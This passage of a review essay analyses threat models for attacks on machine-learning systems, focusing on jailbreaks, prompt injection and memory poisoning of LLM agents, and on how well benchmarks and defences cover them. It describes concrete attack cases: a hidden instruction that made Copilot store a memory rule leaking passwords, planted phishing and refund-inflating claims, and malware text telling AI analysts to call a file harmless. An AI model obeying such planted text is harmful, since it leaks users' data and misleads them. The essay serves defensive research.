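Goodfellow had already disagreed with his co-authors in the 2018 paper, where his view has its own subsection. Gilmer and colleagues argued that if nobody knows what the attacker can do, a model that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more for security whether an attacker can easily find the errors, whether other models share them, and whether an attacker can exploit them repeatedly. He cited the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that computes altered pictures directly from the model's gradient. These pictures have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

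He is surely right about attackers who can compute where the errors are. But the random lines on MNIST worked by luck, which depends on how common errors are among the inputs an attacker happens to try. Volume therefore matters more when attackers are unskilled.

The norm bound began as a toy problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy adopted it because it made testing easy. A picture very close to one with a known label should have the same label, so a researcher can create new test pictures without having anyone label them. Goodfellow and his colleagues hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reported that this had not happened by 2018, and that the best methods trained directly on the measure. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can still be useful basic science if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks.

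Rando and colleagues defend the bound in similar terms. They argue that robustness within it is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and that the bound let researchers compare methods. They regard even this toy problem as largely unsolved after a decade. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, call such constraints "tractable but incomplete". They add that an attacker with no constraints can typically get past any defence, so a meaningful test needs some limit.

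This is a good argument for using the bound in research. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes fails against the wider set. It is a weaker argument for deploying the resulting defences. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate may protect against an attack that nobody is making, but leave the system more exposed to one that needs no skill. Rando and colleagues accept a version of this point, and ask researchers to state whether a paper aims to address a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding.

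### Two candidates for indistinguishability

Within months, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) described the kind of scenario that Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find. It examined ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and called the standard threat model "entirely appropriate" for them. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, not just any that happens to pass, and wants users to notice no change to it. The network can also study the blocker's model in full, because the software runs on users' own computers. Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual detectors with success rates of 100%.

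The scenario fixes the starting point and gives the attacker a reason for stealth, but strict indistinguishability seems more than he needs, since the user never sees the original advertisement to compare with the altered one. The perturbation bound also fits less well than the authors' remark suggests. One detector was insensitive to small changes in pixels, so Tramèr and colleagues added up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo it was meant to detect. The logo looked exactly the same on the page, even though the attack did not consist of small changes to pixel values.

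Ballot papers are a closer match. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a ballot printer. The attacker adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside their candidate's name, so that the counting model reads it as filled in. If the voter marks a rival, the ballot seems to contain two votes, and in the worst case officials discard it. The noise must be too faint to make the voter suspicious, even when compared with clean bubbles on the same page.

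Such an attack is physically possible, at least in the laboratory. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, had already fooled ballot classifiers with printed and scanned noise. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 examples to compare six attacks on four models. The attacks that worked best on digital images limited the 2-norm or the ∞-norm, while those that worked best on paper limited the 1-norm or the 2-norm, depending on the model. Defenders who tested only digital files would therefore have misjudged which attack works best on paper.

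However, Kamal and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and no US election uses those models. Invisibility would also work against the attacker in a hand recount, because people would see blank bubbles and count them correctly. The scenario shows that near-indistinguishability can matter to an attacker, but it remains hypothetical.

### Research practice in 2025 and 2026

In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) agreed with the criticism that much published work had no link to specific security concerns, but they still described imperceptibility as a key premise of an adversarial perturbation. They listed four kinds of imperceptibility, including changes that software detectors miss.

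Some recent work on images also keeps the standard rules. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines the attack by a norm and a radius ε. In medical imaging, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses a norm bound and notes that many applications also require changes to be imperceptible. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies other norms and notes that some realistic changes, such as spatial transformations, are large in any of them. These three examples don't show how common the rules still are.

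In research on language models, by contrast, Rando and colleagues report that the attacker is almost always allowed to send any input. They attribute the difference to what counts as a successful attack. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the correct answer changes too, so researchers studying image classifiers needed a way to require that the picture still showed a cat. If a developer forbids a language model from giving instructions for making explosives, the rule applies whatever the user types, so there is no original input to stay close to. Rando and colleagues think that allowing any input has made attacks and defences harder to compare.

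Dropping the bound removed an artificial constraint, but "unbounded" attacks still fall into several of the 2018 action spaces. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot in a private conversation may be able to type anything. The EchoLeak email had to carry working instructions, which makes it content-constrained, but no person had to open it or find it convincing. The phishing emails aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant must also look genuine to the reader. Asking office workers to report suspicious messages might therefore help against the phishing emails, but it would do little against EchoLeak and nothing against the jailbreak.

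## Who attacks whom, and who can defend

To decide who should stop an attack, we need to know who supplies the malicious material, who is harmed, who could prevent the harm, and what means they have to prevent it. Knowing what the attacker can send is not enough. The usual answers for each family of attack are below.

| Attack | Who supplies the malicious material | Who bears the harm | Who can stop it | That party's main defences |
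|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The person whose input the model judges, such as a spammer | The model's operator and the people who rely on its decisions | The operator | Retraining, a second check by other means, limits on test inputs |
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer, and anyone the answer helps the user to harm | The developer | Training the model to refuse, filtering answers, closing accounts |
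| Prompt injection | An outsider whose text the model reads | The user and the user's employer | The company that connects the model to data and tools | Restricting what the model can read, send and change |
| Poisoning | Someone who contributes training data or a ready-made model | Everyone who later relies on the model | The developer who collects the data | Checking sources, removing suspicious records before training |
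| Model extraction | A customer, though each query may look harmless | The model's owner | The owner | Limiting queries and the detail in answers, watching for copying |

In evasion, the party that can defend the system usually wants to. A mail provider, for example, loses customers if spam gets through, and it can change its filter quickly. The roles can be less familiar, as in the ad-blocking case that Tramèr and colleagues studied, where the attacker is an advertising network and the victim is a person at home who doesn't want to see ads.

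In a jailbreak the user wants the forbidden answer, so warning users is pointless and no user will report the attack. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can filter the answers, but often only the model's developer can retrain it. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can run it without filters or accounts, and most of the defences in the table no longer work.

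Prompt injection harms users, who can do little to prevent it. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) discusses ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which OpenAI's agent can act for the user. OpenAI offered a "logged out mode", in which the agent cannot access the user's accounts, and advised people to use the logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on trusted sites. Willison praised the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. He also welcomed OpenAI's monitoring for new attacks across all its users, which no single customer could do.

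Prompt injection doesn't need an attacker. Willison describes a chatbot that drew on the documentation for his software and began to answer as a witty gerbil, because his release notes contained an example that told a model to pretend to be one. Restricting what an assistant can do limits the damage from such accidents too, whereas tracking down hostile senders would not.

The harm from poisoning can come months after the attack, and the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer who collected the bad data. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 932 papers on attacks against language models, leaves training-time attacks out of its classification because they need "a fundamentally different threat model". AI agents have blurred the boundary between training-time attacks and other attacks. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026)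 studies attackers who plant false notes in an agent's long-term memory or hide instructions in an add-on that the agent uses. Researchers call both poisoning, but neither changes the training data, so the model's developer can't stop them by cleaning it. The company that runs the agent has to check the agent's memory and add-ons.

In model extraction, each query could come from an honest customer. The owner may be able to detect the copying only from a pattern across thousands of queries, and any limit strict enough to stop it may also annoy honest heavy users. Making the model more accurate would not help, since the thief would get a better copy.

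A product team that knows only that it faces "adversarial attacks" therefore can't tell whether to retrain the model, cut its permissions or limit how often users can query it, or whether the defence is the team's responsibility. The names of specific attack families are more informative, which is why people argue about the boundaries between families.

### The dispute over jailbreaks and prompt injection

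Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and by March 2024 he was complaining that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He defines a jailbreak as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and a prompt injection as an attack on an application. He says prompt injection is possible only because the application's developer has joined trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt.

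People often distinguish jailbreaking, in which a user works against the developer, from prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user. Willison's main example of prompt injection fits this distinction, since a stranger emails someone's assistant and tells it to forward the latest sales figures. But his definition also includes attacks by users. A user who makes a translation app talk like a pirate has carried out a prompt injection, because the app joined the user's text to the developer's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, in which the attacker is the end user, from indirect injection, in which the attacker is whoever supplies the outside material, but it discusses both under one heading with jailbreaks.

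Willison separates prompt injection from jailbreaking for a practical reason. A detector sold for prompt injection but trained on jailbreaks may block a user who asks for a bedtime story containing a napalm recipe, yet let through the email about the sales figures. That email contains no dangerous words or forbidden subjects for a filter to detect, and the same sentence would be a legitimate request if the mailbox's owner had typed it.

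He also thinks the stakes differ. In his view, a jailbreak usually leads to an embarrassing screenshot, and in 2024 he doubted that he had heard of a real crime that depended on one. Models were much weaker then, so this part of his argument is less convincing now. His point about injection holds up better. The harm depends on what the application can do, so a translation app with no access to anything can do little damage.

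By contrast, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The entry groups the two because in both cases someone supplies an input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend, and bypassing safety measures is one such change. An earlier NIST report also placed jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison considered a misclassification.

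There are good reasons for OWASP's grouping of jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison concedes that the two overlap. Many chat products impose their restrictions through developer instructions in the prompt, so a user can break them by injection. Methods designed for jailbreaking can also defeat detectors of injected instructions, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues broke defences against both. A team that tests models can reasonably keep one set of attack methods for both.

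The grouping is less useful to someone deciding what to build, because OWASP puts prompt injection and jailbreaking in one category but prescribes different work for each, some of which only the model's developer can do. According to the entry's Japanese translation, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

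A developer who follows Willison would start with the assistant's permissions. He recommends a rule that Meta published in October 2025, which lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent may have any two of these, but if it needs all three in one session, a person must supervise it. Willison worries that an agent which reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Meta replied that the second property covers any system that matters. The rule does nothing about jailbreaks, since a chatbot with no tools satisfies it and a user can still try to get napalm recipes out of it.

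Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion on X, in which Willison took part, changed his mind. Even so, he later co-wrote the paper by Nasr and colleagues, which tests defences against both.

Neither side's way of dividing attacks quite matches the choice of defence. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of a customer who instructs a support chatbot to reveal a company's internal data, and it does. The user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but better refusal training is a poor remedy. The company should give the chatbot access only to what that customer is entitled to see. The same remedy would fail for an email assistant, which has to read its owner's files to be useful and whose attacker is someone else. So the developer needs to know whose authority the model is using, as well as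 who wrote the instructions. It also matters whether the harm lies in the model's words or its actions, which is how Iyer and colleagues separate safety bypasses from hijacked tools.

Existing tests follow the same division. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of 24 cells by the attacker's goal and the layer of defence the attack gets past. HarmBench, a well-known test of whether models give harmful answers, shared no cell with two leading tests of prompt injection against agents. This is partly because the grid gives indirect injection its own column. Still, a company that cites a good HarmBench score as evidence that its system resists "prompt injection", in OWASP's wide sense, has not tested anything like the stranger's email.

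### Why the National Cyber Security Centre rejects the SQL comparison

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, and Narisetty and colleagues also group the two. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison can mislead. Mitchell reported in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (December 2025) that the centre saw many developers and security professionals drawing the wrong parallel.

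David C sets out the centre's case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Current language models don't enforce a robust boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted content, but developers treat the model's response as if they did. A database can receive commands and data separately, whereas a language model receives a single sequence of text. Marks that label part of the text as data are in that same sequence, and the model has only learned to follow them most of the time.

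ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains that prompt injection may never have the complete fix that SQL injection has. A developer who expects one might buy a product that claims to provide it, then connect the model to systems it should never have reached. The NCSC would rather developers treated the model as a "confusable deputy", according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The NCSC advises developers to assume that this will sometimes happen and to limit what a compromised output can do.

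The centre and Narisetty and colleagues are closer than their titles suggest, because both put the separation outside the model. The SQL comparison is right about the cause of the flaw but misleading about what remains after the repair. Repairing SQL injection removes the flaw altogether, whereas a rule that lets an assistant email colleagues can't establish whether a particular email was the user's idea. A threat model for prompt injection therefore has to cover the consequences of a successful attack, even when the developer has done everything right. "May never" is a forecast, and newer models resist attacks better, but they still have no boundary to enforce.

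### One design against both adversaries

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers hostile users and hostile content in one threat model, with two settings called "user-as-adversary" and "environment-as-adversary". It considers attacks spread over several steps. In the first setting, for example, a user asks an office agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact, and email him the document. Each request is routine, but together they leak a confidential file. In the second, a message planted on a web page sends the agent to a private inbox, where another planted message poses as company policy and gets the agent to send a colleague a phishing link.

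Their defence, ShadowMem, uses a small separate model. After each step, the model updates security notes on what the user wants, any warning signs and any match with known attack patterns. Before the agent's next action, the model checks that action against the notes and either approves it or blocks it with a reason.

| Attack success rate | User as adversary | Environment as adversary |
|---|---|---|
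| No defence | 100% | 93% to 98%, depending on the agent's model |
| ShadowMem | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| ShadowMem, attacker knows its design | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| ShadowMem, stronger attacker who also reads its notes and reasons | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The defence still let the agent complete most legitimate tasks. With a possibly hostile user, the agent completed 94.4% of them. In the injection tests it completed 73.0% on average, compared with about 75% without the defence.

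This is respectable evidence that one design can work against both adversaries, but not that one trained system can, because Wang and colleagues trained ShadowMem separately for each setting. They tested it with different tasks and agent models in each, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The hostile-user test was also small, and its figures would fit two successes in 24 attacks. It did not cover ordinary jailbreaks, where the harm lies in the text the model writes.

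The experiments also show why it matters who the attacker is. When the researchers removed the record of the user's intent from the notes, the average success rate of injections on one agent model rose from 0.7% to 7.5%, while that of hostile users rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%. Removing the known attack patterns instead had more effect on hostile users, whose success rate rose to 20.8%, while that of injections rose to 1.4%. The record of intent helps expose an injected instruction because the instruction departs from what an honest user asked for. It helps less when the user is the attacker, because the record is then the attacker's own account of what he wants.

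One successful attack exploited this. The attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential document, and told it in advance that the file was an outdated copy, that colleagues had moved to the approved version and that deleting it would close a security gap. Nothing the agent could see contradicted these claims, and a human assistant might well have deleted the file too.

Ruan and colleagues found a similar ordering with a different method. In their system, a language model analyses failed defences and rewrites the software around the agent, which controls what the agent sees and which of its proposed actions go ahead. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time when the attacker controlled the user's request, 10.2% when an add-on was compromised, 6.7% when the agent's memory was contaminated, and 1.0% when the attacker controlled outside content. Hand-built defences let through between 13% and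 66% of attacks. Both studies therefore support a category of attacks on what agents do, which is much narrower than "adversarial attack". Within that category, a hostile user remains the harder problem.

### Attackers with a fair claim

The word "attacker" suggests someone in the wrong. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert et al., 2020) points out that people can use these techniques for good ends, and that defences against them can help to suppress dissent. Suppose a protester wears patterned glasses so that a police camera can't identify her. If we apply the table's questions, she supplies the malicious material, the police bear the harm, and the company that sold them the model can stop her by making it more robust, which may lead to her arrest.

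Other families also have sympathetic attackers. A patient who uses membership inference to find out whether a company trained a model on her medical records may have no other way to learn it. An illustrator who alters her pictures before posting them, to damage the models of companies that take them without permission, is poisoning training data. Willison mentions people who want models without safety filters so that they can ask how to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server, a routine question about stopping programs. If a model refuses and the user gets an answer by rewording the question, the user has carried out a jailbreak by the usual definition without harming anyone.

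Security engineers use "attack" as a neutral technical term, even for the work of colleagues they pay to break into their own systems. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where the word only means acting against what the operator intended. It becomes a problem when a rule requires others to protect the operator's intention. Remote biometric identification, where the law permits it, is among the EU AI Act's high-risk uses, so the duty to guard against "adversarial examples" can apply to cameras that look for demonstrators as well as those that look for burglars.

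Gilmer and colleagues describe a scenario in which cameras screen for a banned group. That group might be known card cheats at a casino or members of a persecuted minority at a railway station. The attackers' disguises, the guards and the most robust model could be identical in both cases. Only the losses would differ, and only if whoever writes the threat model counts what happens to the people the cameras catch.

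## How context decides what counts as a prompt injection

An AI agent might read a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants only a summary, the sentence is content, and the agent should at most mention it. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a command. If an outsider planted it to obtain a report that the user meant to keep private, it is an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues use this sentence in *The Devil is in the Context*. They also describe an email that asks for details of a company's planned share sale, which may be an ordinary request if a colleague sent it and an injection if anyone else did.

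A filter that examined only the words could not distinguish these cases. Prompt injection is a far narrower category than "adversarial attack", and it usually involves the same kinds of attacker, victim and defender, so it is a fair test of how finely we have to divide a category before a defender can use it to decide what to do.

Some researchers have tried to include context in the definition. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if its source lacks authorisation and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's goal. When a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the user's goal, so it is legitimate. A definition based only on the text's source would put the recipe in the same class as an instruction to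 email out all the user's data.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, drop the requirement that a prompt injection contain an instruction. In one of their cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer claims $1,074.99 in his evidence. Zhang and colleagues call this an injection even if he commands nothing, because he is trying to set an amount that isn't his to set. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be an ordinary lie, because the buyer is the proper source for that information.

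This boundary makes sense but is harder to apply than it sounds. Two people independently checked 111 draft cases against the definition's three conditions. They agreed on only 84.7% of cases for the condition about authority, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two, even though the researchers had designed the cases to make the authority explicit.

### Nine dimensions

Chang and colleagues focus less on what counts as a prompt injection and more on how injections differ. They classify each injection together with the user's task and the system it enters, using nine dimensions with two categories each. Injections in the second category of a dimension generally require more from the attacker or depend on the system having particular features.

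| What one must know | Dimension | Simpler form | More demanding form | Defence that the second form may get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts contain parts of it | Filters that check each text separately |
| The instruction | Interpretability | A reviewer can read it as it stands | A reviewer must translate or decode it | Human review, detectors that know fewer languages or codes than the agent |
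| The instruction | Conditionality | It applies at once | It applies only if some condition holds | Tests that run the agent on a dummy task |
| The user's task | Topic | Unrelated to the task | About the same subject as the task | Filters that look for text that doesn't belong |
| The user's task | Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of authorised actions | Checks on which tools the agent uses |
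| The user's task | Task completion | Stops or spoils the task | Leaves the task properly done | Checks that the task got done |
| The system | Source | One the system doesn't trust | One the system trusts | Limits on what untrusted text can influence |
| The system | Visibility | The user can see it | The user's view omits or conceals it | Human review |
| The system | Lasting change | Affects the current session | Changes the agent's memory, skills or settings | Removal of the original text |

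The groups overlap a little, since nobody can label the intended effect without also knowing which tools the agent has.

Whether planted text adds an action or only changes the result depends on the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an unpaid invoice for $500. A planted instruction to pay the invoice adds an action that nobody requested, and a system that permits only reading and summarising will block it. If the planted instruction is to report the total as $50, the agent takes exactly the actions the user wanted but gives the wrong number. Restricting the agent's permissions is good advice against EchoLeak, but it doesn't prevent this error.

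The labels describe what the attacker intends, so an attack designed to let the model complete its task keeps that label even when a weak model fails at the task. The labels also don't rank attacks by difficulty. For example, a human reader won't see text in a hidden comment on a web page, but a detector that reads the page's source can find it as easily as any other text.

Chang and colleagues also labelled six publicly documented attacks on real products, and no two got the same set of labels. They chose the six for their differences, so the result shows that such attacks exist but not how common each kind is.

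### The assistant with a poisoned memory

Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if it passes two tests. It must capture something the other dimensions can't fully express. Moving an attack from one category to the other must also materially change the defender's position, for instance whether an existing defence works, what it must observe or where it must intervene.

They illustrate the second test with assistants that have long-term memory. Such assistants keep a user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit rules, such as "always respond formally", from one conversation to the next (Microsoft, 2026). An outsider who gets an instruction or a false fact into that memory can influence every later conversation.

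Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, describes his attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026). He prepared what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein, with instructions hidden in the middle. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. After the user replied, whether yes or no, Copilot saved a new rule in its memory. From then on, until someone cleared the memory, Copilot sent any password the user pasted into a conversation to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the memory flaw by December 2025 and closed the route for leaking data by March 2026.

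Suppose a similar assistant had a defence that limits how text from untrusted sources can influence sensitive actions. The defence would cover a document that tried to make the assistant leak something immediately. It might not cover the stored rule, because by the time the rule takes effect the assistant is reading its own memory, which the system may trust. Chang and colleagues say this is not a weakness in the defence, since nobody designed it to cover stored rules. The developer needs a further control on what the assistant writes to memory and how it uses that memory. Lasting change therefore passes the second test. It also passes the first, because it is separate from conditionality. The user's reply determined when Copilot would store the rule, while the memory determined how long the effect would last.

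A sceptic could answer that the original defence would work again if the system kept the "untrusted" mark on anything it saved from an untrusted document. That seems right, but keeping the mark is itself a control on memory, and a developer is unlikely to build it without first seeing that stored instructions are a separate problem.

Rehberger recommends that an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise just suggest one. He also objects that Copilot's memory was on by default while, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to it left no entries in the audit log. Such controls on memory would not be an obvious priority for someone defending against one-off injections, and they would have been pointless for the version of Copilot in Outlook, which had no memory when Rehberger last checked.

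### What nine benchmarks leave untested

If injections differ in ways that matter to defences, tests need to include the kinds that a given product will meet. Chang and colleagues labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks, the standard collections for testing defences. Most of the benchmarks consist largely of attacks that are visible, readable and unconditional, that arrive in one piece, and that change nothing permanently. Attacks without those properties come mainly from a few benchmarks built to study them. A benchmark with many attacks may still have little variety. LLMail-Inject, which came out of a public competition, has 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, all within four scenarios.

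Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Nineteen of these combinations (13%) were missing from all nine benchmarks. The gaps are concentrated among the more demanding forms. Of the 36 combinations that pair two of those forms, 15 (42%) were missing. Some gaps are easy to fill, since anyone can encode an existing attack, but conditional attacks, attacks in several pieces and attacks on memory usually require a new test environment.

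The figures depend on which benchmarks Chang and colleagues chose. They wanted variety and included several benchmarks because each specialises in a rare property, so a company that runs only one or two popular benchmarks will cover less than their figures suggest. Adding more specialised benchmarks would presumably have closed some gaps. Their standard for coverage is also lenient, because they count a combination as covered if a single benchmark covers it. Even covering every pair of properties would leave many combinations of three untested. Some labels also rest on limited information. The full data for one benchmark isn't public, so they worked from its paper, and two others don't specify whether the agent is supposed to trust the source.

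### Forty cases and forty variants

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the gaps hide real failures. They took all 40 user tasks from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and picked one attack at random for each. A language model rewrote every case so that the attack was conditional, matched the topic of the task and targeted only the content of authorised actions. An automated labeller checked the rewritten cases, accepting 35 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

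They ran both sets on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, with no defence and with each of four defences. They also ran Meta SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist injection.

| Configuration | How it works | Attack success, originals | Attack success, variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Luna alone | 0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| CaMeL | One model plans from trusted input, another handles untrusted text, and policies limit tool calls | 0% | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
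| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task | 0% | 20% (8 of 40) |
| DeBERTa detector | A small model classifies text as injected or not | 0% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| PromptArmor | A language model finds and removes injected instructions | 0% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| SecAlign-70B | Training to resist injection | 0% | 17.5% (7 of 40) |

A tester with only the original cases would have concluded that Luna needed no defence and that all the defences were equally good. The rise from no successes to seven is also unlikely to be luck, because a split that uneven would occur roughly once in a hundred such experiments if the two sets were equally hard for the undefended model.

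The ranking of the defences is much less certain. Each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so MELON's apparent disadvantage against no defence is a single case, and the two detectors' advantage is four cases. MELON's poor result is at least what we would expect from the taxonomy. An attack that is triggered only by a particular kind of request may not activate when MELON reruns the agent without the user's task, in which case MELON finds no matching action and doesn't flag the attack. But the variants differ from the originals in three properties, and we can't tell from the experiment which one was responsible.

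The defences also differed in how many of the users' tasks the agent completed while under attack on the variants: 90% with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% (11 of 40) with CaMeL. PromptArmor and the detector let through the same number of attacks, so PromptArmor was the better choice here. CaMeL's low attack success rate is harder to interpret, because an agent that completes so few tasks may sometimes escape an attack only because it never gets far enough to carry it out.

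In an appendix, Chang and colleagues repeat the experiment with two older models. Without a defence, attack success rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini. CaMeL again had the lowest attack success on the variants, at 2.5% and 5%. So the main result doesn't depend on one model, but each figure comes from a single run, and the experiment covers only one set of office tasks and one combination of properties out of many. The rewriting could also alter the user's task and the test for a successful attack, so the variants may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the labels. Chang and colleagues accept this and call the changes "descriptive comparisons rather than isolated causal effects".

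### Attacks that stay on the user's task

Larger studies support the suspicion that attacks are more dangerous when they stay close to what the user asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker could add an instruction to print a single word instead of the announcement, or to write the announcement as usual but move the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m.

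They tested seven models and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. For every model, attacks aimed at a slightly wrong or harmful version of the right answer succeeded more often than attacks aimed at an unrelated outcome. On language tasks such as answering questions, the gap was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for wrong answers and 1.7 to 17.3 for harmful ones. The success rate against SecAlign-70B was 3.2% for unrelated outcomes, 36.7% for wrong answers and 18.4% for harmful ones, which makes its failures in the smaller experiment more credible. However, the model that generated these attacks was given the user's request and a correct answer, and most real attackers would know less.

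Zhang and colleagues ran the better-controlled experiment. In each of their 90 cases, they fixed the task, the attacker, where the attacker could plant text and the intended harm, and varied only what the attacker tried to make the agent believe. For example, a buyer seeking an inflated refund could ask for the larger amount outright, invent a rule that adds the repair cost, warn that a smaller refund would trigger a chargeback, or state that the larger amount was the authorised one.

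Averaged over five models, a defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of outright requests to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time, and false accounts of what a displayed figure means 9.5%. Claims about the current state also worked better than requests when there was no defence, which may explain part of their higher rate. False accounts of a figure had no such advantage, so this can't explain theirs. A defence that checks tool calls against a policy, as Progent does, made little difference, with 15.4% of attacks succeeding against 17.0% without it. Resolving the dispute requires a refund, so the agent used the right tool and only entered the wrong amount.

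All 90 cases interfere with a task already in progress, mostly by changing the content of an action the task requires. So even attacks this similar on Chang and colleagues' dimensions differ in ways that matter to a detector. By their rule, the belief targeted by an attack looks like a good candidate for a tenth dimension.

### Two other ways to divide the attacks

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven parts. Five are in the planted text: harmless-looking cover material, any concealment, a break from the trusted instructions, a step that gets the model to exceed or misuse its authority, and the payload, which states what the attacker wants done. The other two are the route by which the text reaches the model and the channel that returns results to the attacker.

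His aim is to help investigators compare incidents, and he says it is "not to guide guardrail construction". He asks them to label what the attacker wants rather than how the attacker words it, because many different sentences can lead a model to the same action. In June 2025, for example, the security firm Check Point reported malware containing text that told AI analysts to declare the file harmless. The text failed on the models Check Point tried. An investigator who had recorded the attacker's goal could recognise a better-written later version that shared no words with the original.

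McHugh doesn't need a field for the user's task because his investigators usually start with a text they already believe is malicious, whereas a defence has to decide whether it is. He also treats concealment as a single part, whether the attacker is hiding from people, filters or the model's own safety training. Chang and colleagues separate visibility from interpretability because making hidden text visible helps reviewers only if they can then understand it. McHugh leaves measuring how his labels relate to attack success to future work.

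McHugh, though, records something useful to defenders about the return channel that the nine dimensions leave out. Blocking an assistant's outside connections can stop data theft, but it can't stop the assistant from giving the user a false total. Rehberger argues that the outside channel is the only part of an attack like EchoLeak that a vendor can realistically control. Because this distinction changes the choice of defence so much, it seems to meet Chang and colleagues' standard.

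The 24-cell grid from Iyer and colleagues also ties categories to defences, but much more coarsely, putting all indirect prompt injection in one column. They define that column by the defence that would neutralise it, a model that perfectly distinguishes the privileges of the system, the user and outside data. Such a model would not obey commands from the buyer in the refund dispute, but it might still believe his figure.

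In that column, AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark, InjecAgent, occupy the same two cells. A developer who used only the grid might therefore conclude that AgentDojo covers those cells adequately, and would have no reason to write the variants on which Luna failed. The grid is more useful for finding larger gaps, such as the lack of any standard test for attacks that run up a company's computing bill.

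The two audits also show that a coverage percentage means little by itself. Iyer and colleagues report that their three main benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells, or 25%, while Chang and colleagues' nine cover 87% of paired properties. Weighting Iyer and colleagues' cells by the number of known attack types in each would raise their figure to about 80%. They reasonably reject that weighting because it rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers have already studied most. Dividing the grid more finely could also raise the percentage, although they claim it could only lower it. Their benchmarks cover four of the six cells in the row for bypassing safety training. If that row were split into two and the benchmarks covered the same four columns in each, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%.

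### When to stop splitting

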